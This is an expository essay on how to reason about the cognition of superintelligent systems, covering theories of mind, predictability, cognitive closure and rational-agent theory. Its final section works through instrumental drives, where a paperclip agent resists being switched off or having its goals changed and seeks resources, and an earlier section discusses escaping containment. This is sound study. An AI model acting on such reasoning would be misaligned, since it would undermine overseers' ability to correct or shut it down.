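# How to reason about the cognition of superintelligent systems from general theories of mind

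## Superintelligence, theories of mind and the range of possible minds

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive domains. No one has observed one, so every expectation about how it would reason, learn or plan is an inference. Many of these inferences start from general theories of mind, which are accounts of what minds are and how they work, meant to apply to humans, animals, machines and other possible minds.

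Psychologists use "theory of mind" differently, to mean the ability to attribute mental states to others. A child shows this ability when they understand that a friend who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it in its old place. The child can do this without any view about what minds are.

### Superintelligence and its forms

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the present concept from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set a slightly weaker test, requiring an intellect to outperform humans by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of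 interest". In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. Bostrom estimates, in a passage Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost still to such a mind. If a teacup took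 half a second to reach the floor, the fall would seem to last about 83 minutes to an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across very general domains, according to Bostrom's definition as given in the EA Forum's glossary. A million cooperating programs, each about as able as one good scientist, might qualify if they could coordinate well enough. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that this form suits work that can be divided into parts. It helps less with a task like finding one fact on the internet, which ten people will do only a little sooner than one person, while one person working at ten times normal speed will do it in a tenth of the time.

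The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, following Bostrom, defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals. More time would not help a chimpanzee do algebra, and a system would be beyond us in a similar way if it understood proofs that no human could follow, however long they studied them.

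Existing knowledge applies to some of these forms more than others. An emulation would start with a human memory and human biases, so ordinary psychology would apply to it, at least until life at such a speed had changed it. The study of organisations offers some guidance on a collective. Forecasters can rely on neither for a quality superintelligence, so general theories of mind matter most in that case. Emulations and collectives may also become harder to forecast, because Bostrom holds that each form could eventually build the others.

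Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that minds line up on a scale with narrow AI at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any weighting of those goals and environments into one number would be arbitrary. Even humans fail at some tasks, such as sensing electric fields in water or computing a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone even in its strong areas to errors that few people would make.

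Their criticism weakens the idea of smooth progress towards superintelligence more than it weakens the definition. A system that beat humans at nearly every task would rank above them under nearly any weighting of those tasks, so the definition doesn't need a single scale. The list of tasks is still vague, since "domains of interest" presumably means domains of interest to humans. In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a further reply. Even if intelligence is a loose collection of capacities, the concern about self-improving machines still stands, provided that some of the important capacities can keep growing.

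### What a claim about a mind is a claim about

Two people can agree about what a chess program will do but disagree about how it does it. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies this scheme to AI. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. For a chess program, the problem is to find, in any legal position, a move that gives the best result against the best replies.

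The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it uses. One program may search millions of continuations and score the position at the end of each, while another may pass the position through a neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections, and search very little. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery. A laptop, a purpose-built chip or, very slowly, a person with pencil and paper could carry out the same search. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, gives the examples of Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a human sorting index cards by hand.

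We can safely predict that a strong chess program will not give away its queen for nothing, whatever procedure it uses, but only some strong programs look twelve moves ahead. Claims about a superintelligence can likewise concern its answers or its procedure. The prediction that it will reason according to probability theory could be right about its answers but wrong about its procedure, because its estimates could fit together as the theory requires even if nothing inside the system stores or multiplies probabilities. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that a symbolic account can usefully describe the problem that human thought solves, even if human thought runs on something like a neural network rather than on symbols and rules.

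Arguments at the computational level depend on correctly identifying the problem a system solves, which is easier for a chess program than for a large language model. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, but people use it to count, translate or write code. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues (2024), who predicted from the training task that these models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even where its frequency should make no difference. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4, a model from 2023, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Anyone who assumed the problem was counting would have predicted no gap. These figures are dated, since newer models have long overtaken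 GPT-4, but it is still possible to reason as McCoy and colleagues did, predicting an oddity in a system's behaviour from its training task without knowing its algorithm.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) had made a related distinction between three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances, using the example of a person playing against a chess computer. From the physical stance, the player traces the effects of electrical inputs through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, although only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, the player reads the program and assumes that every part does its job. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, from which the player ascribes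 goals and information to the machine, works out the most rational move given both, and expects the machine to make it.

Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical one and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. A player can refuse to treat the machine as rational, but will lose. Dennett also listed the method's weak points. The opponent may not know what goals or information the machine has, several moves may be equally good, or a design flaw may lead the machine to do something no rational player would do. The opponent may also be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which would be the normal situation for a human facing a superintelligence.

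Dennett thought the intentional stance could extend to creatures with nothing human about them. Visitors to a distant planet might find things that move, multiply and react to events. If natural selection had shaped these creatures, the visitors could work out what helps and what endangers them, ascribe suitable beliefs and desires, and begin to predict their behaviour. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because the visitors apply the categories of rationality, perception and action without assuming that the creatures share human tastes and foibles. It differs from anthropomorphism in the usual, faulty sense, which means attributing human traits without adequate grounds.

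The example depends heavily on natural selection, though. The visitors can guess what the creatures want because they know that the creatures' ancestors had to survive and reproduce. An artificial system has a training objective instead, and the goals it ends up with may not match that objective. Saying that a system believes something also creates expectations about what else it can do. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) notes that someone who says a thermostat thinks it is cold does not expect to discuss the weather with it. Someone who says ChatGPT thinks a certain player is the Wimbledon champion does expect to be able to talk to it about tennis, and may also expect it to check its words against the world as a person would, which a simple chatbot cannot do.

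### The space of possible minds

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman argued that researchers should stop looking for one major boundary between things with minds and things without. Infants, adults, chimpanzees, dogs and computers running different programs differ from one another in many ways, and Sloman expected a map of these differences to show many separate divisions: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". To make the map, researchers would survey what different minds can and cannot do, then explain which mechanisms give them those abilities. Sloman's later paper "An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness" added the idea of a niche, a set of requirements that a given sort of mind meets. Ball (2022), who quotes the 1984 paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, says the mapping has scarcely begun.

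*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the best-known picture of the space of possible minds. It shows minds in general as a sphere, with all humans inside a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that might be much smarter than us but would still be people as we understand people, and a larger region around the ellipse contains whatever such minds might grow into. The sphere is part of a wider space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection, a process that produces complex designs without being a mind. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia.

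Yudkowsky warns about generalising over possible minds. Even for minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications. A claim that all these minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true.

The argument from the range of possible minds works well against unconditional generalisations such as "all minds fear death", which a single counterexample refutes, but not against claims that follow from a condition. For example, every player that never makes a losing move will avoid defeat from a drawn position, however many possible players there are. Theorists who want to generalise about superintelligences need conditional claims like this, with high competence as the condition.

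In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) tries to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. Yampolskiy argues that if materialism is true, software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind, so every mind can be treated as a program. A program is a string of binary digits, which is a whole number, so the set of possible minds is a subset of the whole numbers. To show that this set is infinite, Yampolskiy imagines a mind with a favourite number N, copies it, and changes the favourite to N+1. Repeating this produces new minds without end. In principle, one could list all possible minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode a mind. But Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide such questions about what an arbitrary program does. To get around this, Yampolskiy puts an arbitrary time limit on the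 test.

The proof that there are infinitely many possible minds does not show that they vary much, because minds that differ only in their favourite number would think almost identically. Yampolskiy also argues that because a human mind has a finite number of states, some minds have too many states for a human ever to understand them fully. This is correct if full understanding means representing every state, but people understand a good deal about gases, economies and chess programs without representing all their states.

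The computer scientist Murray Shanahan charts possible minds rather than counting them as Yampolskiy does. *Conscious exotica* (2016) takes up Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds" and includes in that space animals, extraterrestrials, artificial systems and creatures that could have evolved on Earth but never did. The chart has two axes, one for how human-like a being is and one for its capacity for consciousness. Humans score high on both. The "conscious exotica" of the title would be conscious but extremely unlike anything in terrestrial biology. The chart is easy to grasp, but it reduces every cognitive difference to a single measure of human-likeness. Language models are hard to place on that measure. Shanahan's 2024 paper describes their behaviour as very human-like on the surface and what goes on underneath as "radically exotic", so their position on the axis depends on which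 level one considers.

These maps don't show which minds people will build. Human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so an AI could be very unlike us, but we can't infer from this how likely that is, because engineers don't pick designs at random. They work with particular methods, data and budgets, and they keep what performs well. Similarly, library books are rarely gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's formal arguments show that very bad outcomes are possible, but Goertzel complains that the two often discuss those outcomes as though the arguments had shown them to be likely. We also can't infer that future AIs will be human-like from the fact that today's language models learn from human writing. That is a reason to expect some human-like features in current models, but a much more capable successor might not keep them.

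### Cognition and consciousness

Shanahan's second axis concerns consciousness, which is a separate question from how a system thinks. A system is conscious, in the usual philosophical sense, if it feels like something to be that system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he says that being a bat probably feels like something and being a stone probably doesn't. Cognition includes perceiving, remembering, inferring and planning, which observers can test for through a system's behavior.

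Cognition and consciousness go together in humans, but other systems may have one without the other. Shanahan, in the talk *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), doubted that general intelligence requires consciousness, and imagined an AI that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence likewise leaves open whether the system has any experience. Evidence about consciousness is also harder to agree on than evidence about cognition. Seth holds that whether a system is conscious is a fact that social consensus cannot settle, while Shanahan follows Wittgenstein in tying talk of consciousness to what is public, namely bodies, brains and behaviour. Whether a system is conscious may even depend on physical details that do not affect what it can work out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides Marr's implementation level into three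 for this reason, separating a system's internal causal structure from its functions as an organism and from its coupling to an environment. The chapters that follow deal mainly with cognition.

In late 2026 no AI system meets the definition of superintelligence. The strongest systems surpass leading human experts in some demanding fields, including parts of mathematics, but still fail at things that a competent person would get right. Evidence about what more capable systems might be like comes from arguments about prediction, theories of rational agency, theorems that link competence to internal structure, and the physical and computational limits on any problem-solver. It also comes from the study of the human mind, experiments on language models, and the record of machines that have overtaken people in particular domains.

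## How well a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

An old objection to forecasting how a superintelligence would think is that people can't know in advance what something much smarter than them will do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a being with greater than human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either. To show such a character solving a problem, an author has to supply the solution, and an author who could always do that would be as intelligent as the character.

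Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, extended the argument from characters to history. He reasoned that models that extrapolate from the past will stop working once minds greater than ours drive progress. He called this point the Singularity, and wrote that science fiction writers already "felt an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity", which correspond roughly to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight.

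The argument is weaker for minds whose only advantage is speed. An author can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second. Similarly, a team of analysts could work out what a fast human-like mind would decide, although it would have made many more decisions by the time they finished. But extra time doesn't help an author who could never find the solution.

Vinge still thought he could guess some things about such minds without knowing any particular plan they would form. He guessed that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would find a way to escape, and that a strongly superhuman mind would probably contain many parts, some of them very competent on their own. He also thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop.

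### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the objection into a short proof by contradiction. Its conclusion is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. The steps are:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
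3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

In chess, someone who can predict a decision can also make it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves.

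However, a person with access to a machine could predict it without having its skill. A reader commented on the Arbital entry that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right, given far more time than anyone has. This person would understand chess no better than before. We could say that the person and the paper together play as well as Deep Blue, but then the proof no longer concerns what a person can predict with tools. The entry deals with this by limiting its claim about chess programs to predictions made without a machine's help.

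Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, reaches a very different conclusion by assuming that a human can read an AI's source code, learn its strategy in any game, and choose the best response, while the AI has no similar access to the human's brain. Under these assumptions, he proves that no AI can be superhuman, which he defines as beating the human in at least one game, never losing to the human in any game, and never playing worse than an average person.

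Ismail's proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The total prize grows each time a player continues, but whoever stops gets the larger share. A human who knows when the AI will stop can stop one turn earlier. The AI could avoid this by stopping at once, but people in experiments earn more by continuing, so it would be playing worse than average. Ismail's definition is very strict, since one lost game disqualifies an AI, and few people could find the best response to a complicated program just by reading it. His result still shows that a player with information about a stronger opponent can predict it.

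The proof also depends on what "accurately predict" means. If it means predicting every decision, the contradiction shows only that a person will get at least one decision wrong. If it means predicting some decisions, there is no contradiction, because correctly predicting a few of a superintelligence's choices doesn't make someone as smart as it is. For example, a child could predict that a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses to win would block a line of two. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible, and notes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win.

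Yampolskiy also cites two results about computer programs in general. One is Rice's theorem, which rules out only a general procedure for establishing what programs will do, so we can still establish what many particular programs will do. The other is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these processes while ignoring the small-scale detail.

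### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and others call it "Vingean uncertainty" when we are unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve. Chess is a simple example that we can quantify.

Suppose a novice is playing a top chess engine, and the engine has 30 legal moves. The novice has no idea which one it will choose, so they give each a probability of 1/30. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The novice's uncertainty about the engine's next move is therefore log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

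Now suppose that the novice knows that the engine wins 99.9% of games like this one. If we count a draw and a loss for the engine as the same result, the novice's uncertainty about the result is:

−0.999 × log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 × log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.01 bits

The novice is therefore about 430 times as uncertain about the next move as about the result. If the engine makes 40 moves in the game, with about 30 options each time, the novice's uncertainty about the whole series is nearly 200 bits, but the result is no harder to predict.

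If anything, 99.9% is too low. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) gives ratings of about 1600 for a good club player, 2800 for a world champion and 3544 for the engine Stockfish 16. Under the standard rating formula, the champion would score about 1.4 points in 100 games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a point, and the club player would score about one point in 70,000 games. These figures are rough, because engine ratings come mostly from games between engines.

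A novice can be sure of losing to a chess engine while knowing little about which moves it will make. Suppose the novice gives each of the engine's 30 legal moves a probability of 1/30. The novice would give the same probabilities for an opponent that picks its moves at random, but would have a good chance of beating it. The difference is that the novice expects the engine's move to be a good one, whichever it is, and doesn't expect that of the random player.

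The novice should also assume that a strange move is probably a blunder if the random player makes it, but that they have probably missed something if the engine does. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains why. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out, so a surprising move from a stronger player is evidence of consequences the weaker player hadn't seen.

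### How often weaker players match an engine's moves

Real players do much better than the imaginary novice. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared chess engines' moves with those people chose in online games. The study sorted players into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games from each. It left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band. The average rating on the site was 1525, so players rated 1900 were good amateurs.

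The study measured how well chess engines predict people, but the rate of agreement is the same in both directions. The strongest version of Stockfish in the study chose the same move as players rated 1900 about 41% of the time. If these players had predicted that Stockfish would play the move they chose, they would have been right in about 41% of positions, against about 3% for a random guess among 30 moves. Their uncertainty would fall from 4.9 bits to about 3.8, even if they had no idea which of the other 29 moves Stockfish might play when they were wrong. They could probably do better if they were trying to predict the engine and had more time for each move.

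Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the intelligence gap between predictor and agent. The chess data do not fit this well. Players rated 1100 matched Stockfish about 36% of the time, only five percentage points less than players rated 1900. The strongest tested version of the engine Leela, which works on quite different principles, agreed with Stockfish on only 47% of moves. Since even strong engines often disagree, an amateur's failure to predict Stockfish's move can't be due only to a lack of skill. Many positions have several good moves, and the choice among them may depend on details of the program.

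McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a neural network called Maia to predict human moves. The version trained on players rated 1900 matched the strongest Leela's moves 63% of the time, although it was imitating much weaker players. Those players themselves matched Leela 46% of the time. Maia's rate may be higher because it learns what such players typically do and leaves out their individual lapses. Maia's design is also based on Leela's, which may explain some of the agreement.

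Match rates can overstate how well a weaker player predicts a stronger one, because some moves are much easier to predict than others. Regan's statistical work is based on the principle that strong players are more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg similarly found that human and engine moves agreed more often in such positions, where the good move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. An amateur might predict every recapture in a game and still miss the quiet move that decides it. Someone overseeing a more capable AI might likewise predict most of its actions but miss the few that matter most.

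### Why predicting the result requires knowing the goal

The novice can predict the result because the engine's programmers built it to win. Suppose instead that the novice thinks the engine is equally likely to have been built to win or to lose, and would achieve either goal 99.9% of the time. The novice's uncertainty about the result rises from 0.01 bits to one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Making the engine stronger would not help, because it would only reach the unknown goal more reliably.

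The engine must also be able to achieve the result. When two equally strong engines play, we can't predict the winner from knowing that both play to win. Nor can we in a game of pure chance, where intelligence doesn't help.

Yampolskiy quotes a reply to Vinge in which Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's goals may be predictable too. Bostrom expected that its makers could influence its values, so someone who knew what the makers valued could narrow the future down to a fairly small number of possibilities. He also expected that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents. The argument about values depends on the makers succeeding in giving the system the goals they intend. Theories of rational agency offer another way to infer goals,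 which the next chapter considers.

We can make some predictions about a stronger mind without knowing its goal, though they rule out very little. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital about people who find a huge alien machine. Without knowing what the machine is for, they could guess that its metal pipes are hard so that they keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who replies that the laws of physics rule out some futures. For example, no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

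### Strategies that people can't list

A person who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to list the ways it could reach that goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but cognitively containable in the wider world, where the novice knows, for example, that it won't knock the pieces over.

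Whether we can contain an agent depends on the domain as well as the agent. People who know the basic strategy of noughts and crosses can always draw, even against a perfect player. But Yudkowsky notes that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. He imagines a program that plays noughts and crosses, turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A program may also surprise us without being smarter than us, if it searches options that people tend not to consider.

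Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. His example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but wouldn't see from a sketch why an air conditioner was a good idea, because its design depends on facts about gases that nobody knew yet.

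The same person could still predict that the house would get cooler if they had good reason to think that the designer wanted this and usually succeeded. They could also feel the cold air once the machine was running. But they couldn't say with confidence that there was no way to cool the house on a hot day far from a river. Uncontainability therefore most weakens claims that a superintelligence has no way to do something. Anyone who designs a secure container for such a system by listing the possible escape routes is assuming that it has no other way out.

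A superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable more often in domains that people understand less. Surprising discoveries are less likely in basic chemistry, which scientists understand in great detail, than in human psychology, where people keep finding new ways to influence one another. Yampolskiy quotes a more general argument that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen what people in the 20th century could do, even though their brains were the same. We have no special reason to think our generation is the first to have found all the important facts.

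### Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

With enough lessons in physics, the person from the 11th century could have understood the air conditioner. Similarly, mathematicians can often follow proofs that they could not have found, including some that AI systems have produced. A superintelligence would be much harder to understand if it used ideas that no human could grasp, however good the teaching.

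Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) argues that there are probably ideas that some types of mind can't grasp. It calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's procedures for forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and we may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably can't grasp what they are.

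McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. He calls it a Humean mind, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that human minds work this way. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it can't perceive one. It might notice the events that atoms explain and feel that they need explaining, but it would remain puzzled. McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but we can't form a concept of that property by looking inward or by studying the brain.

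Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition, not an argument, and that it fits poorly with the history of ideas. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes theories that people can't grasp at all from theories that they can state, test and use but may never find intuitively satisfying. Physicists use quantum mechanics with great success, for example, though many of them find it hard to picture. McGinn's examples may show only that some explanations will never feel right to us.

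The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of closure in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. This is possible because brains and computers are already universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks that suggesting our brains lack something no such aid could supply amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

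Deutsch also guesses that any true AI would be a universal explainer and therefore a person. On this view, a superintelligence could be faster than us and have more memory, but could not have a kind of understanding that we lack. Vinge's fast dog would not count against this, since Deutsch could say that dogs, unlike humans, are not universal explainers.

Readers in the same discussion question whether the ability to carry out a computation is enough for understanding. One gives the example of a young child who could follow the rules of Boolean logic without knowing why they matter or how they relate to anything else. Another notes that universal computation requires unlimited memory, which no brain has. Notebooks can add storage, but understanding may require holding many ideas in mind at once, and a notebook doesn't obviously increase how many a person can hold. Deutsch would need to show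 that people can always break an explanation into pieces small enough to hold in mind and still understand the whole.

McGinn had in effect answered the charge of supernaturalism in 1989, when he argued that a fact one kind of mind can't explain may still be natural and explicable to another kind, just as humans can understand electrons though monkeys can't. Deutsch could still object that such claims are arbitrary, because nobody can point to a particular idea and show that humans will never grasp it. His objection is a good reason not to declare any given problem beyond us, but it doesn't show that no such problem exists.

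In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) raises the possibility that some things are as inconceivable to us as questions are to a paramecium, a single-celled organism. This limit would be more severe than that of McGinn's Humean mind, which at least notices the problems it can't solve. Wolpert stresses how limited human language is, and asks whether our mathematics shares its limits, since people formulate mathematics in language too. If he is right, the success of science is weak evidence for Deutsch's view, because people would have made the same steady progress on the parts of reality they can conceive of without noticing the rest.

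This dispute matters less for day-to-day prediction than it might seem. Even if Deutsch is right, people might need centuries to understand an explanation that a superintelligence finds in a minute, which would be too slow to help them predict its next decision. If some ideas are closed to us, we could still learn their effects from experience. A monkey that can't grasp what an electron is can learn to avoid an electric fence, though probably only after touching it.

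## Reasoning from ideal rational agents

The oldest formal way to infer how a superintelligence would behave is to assume that it is close to an ideal rational agent and work out what such an agent would do. An ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

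We can use this method without guessing the system's moves, but we need a reason to think that very capable agents would be rational in this sense. The usual reason is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they value, so a capable agent would have got rid of the inconsistencies.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. It owns an apple and 100 coins, and it will pay one coin to swap any fruit for one that it prefers. A trader makes three offers:

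1. A pear for the apple. The agent accepts and has 99 coins left.
2. A banana for the pear. The agent accepts and has 98 coins left.
3. An apple for the banana. The agent accepts and has 97 coins left.

The agent has an apple again but three fewer coins. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one coin. Philosophers call this a money pump. It wouldn't work on an agent that ranked apples above bananas and bananas above pears, because that agent would stop trading once it had an apple.

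The agent loses its money because it judges each trade separately. If it foresaw the whole series, it could refuse the first offer and keep its circular preferences. Philosophers have designed money pumps that work even on agents that think ahead, but these need further assumptions about how such agents plan. A money pump also needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences. A superintelligence would therefore have good reason to remove inconsistencies that cause it losses, but less reason to remove those that nobody will ever exploit.

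### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

An agent without circular preferences can rank outcomes, but a ranking doesn't show which risks are worth taking. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof about preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. It covers any agent that meets four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
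- **Transitivity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some mixture of L and N that it finds exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if it prefers L to M, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.

According to the theorem, such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We can set the utility of the car at 1 and of nothing at 0. If the agent finds a 70% chance of the car, and otherwise nothing, exactly as good as a guaranteed bicycle, the bicycle has a utility of 0.7. We can then predict that the agent will keep the bicycle if offered a 60% chance of the car instead, but will give it up for an 80% chance.

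The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, however alien, so the variety of possible minds is no objection to it. But it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would meet those conditions, and it leaves open what the agent values. It also doesn't show that the agent calculates utilities. In Marr's terms, it describes the agent's choices at the computational level without specifying the algorithm.

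### AIXI, the limiting case

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a real agent has to work them out from experience. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that does this as well as possible. AIXI receives observations and rewards, and tries to maximise its total reward. It considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more.

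Suppose that only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and one 12 bits long. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the other 20%. If AIXI goes left, it will get a reward of 10 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. If it goes right, it will get 4 or 20. The expected rewards are:

Left: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Right: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2

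AIXI considers infinitely many programs and looks many steps ahead, so no computer could run it. A real system would need shortcuts, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify which ones. Yet those shortcuts are most of what we would want to know about how the system thinks.

AIXI also has flaws as an ideal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. For example, it might be so sure that trying anything new leads to disaster that it never tries, and so never learns that it is wrong. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it models. It can learn to avoid events that lower its rewards, but it can't represent its own computation as something that runs on a machine and could stop.

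### Self-preservation, goal preservation and resources

Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) used the theory of rational agents to predict how advanced AI systems would behave, whatever their design. One step in the argument is that such systems would come to represent their goals as a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a program that plays both chess and checkers. The program needs a way to weigh one game against the other, which a utility function provides.

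Omohundro then argued that almost all such systems would try to protect themselves, keep their utility functions unchanged and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the argument in 2012, proposing that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. He called these instrumental goals, and added better thinking and better technology to the list.

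The standard example is an agent that values only paperclips. Suppose it expects to make a million of them if nobody interferes:

- **Self-preservation:** if there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, it expects to make only 900,000. It would give up nearly 100,000 paperclips to remove that risk.
- **Goal preservation:** if its owners offer to make it value staples instead, it judges the offer by its present goal. A future with a million staples and no paperclips is worth nothing to it.
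- **Resource acquisition:** a paperclip weighs about a gram, so every extra tonne of steel would let it make about another million.

The reasoning would be the same for an agent that valued only stamps, so we can predict something about an agent without knowing its final goal, which we found hard to do in the previous chapter.

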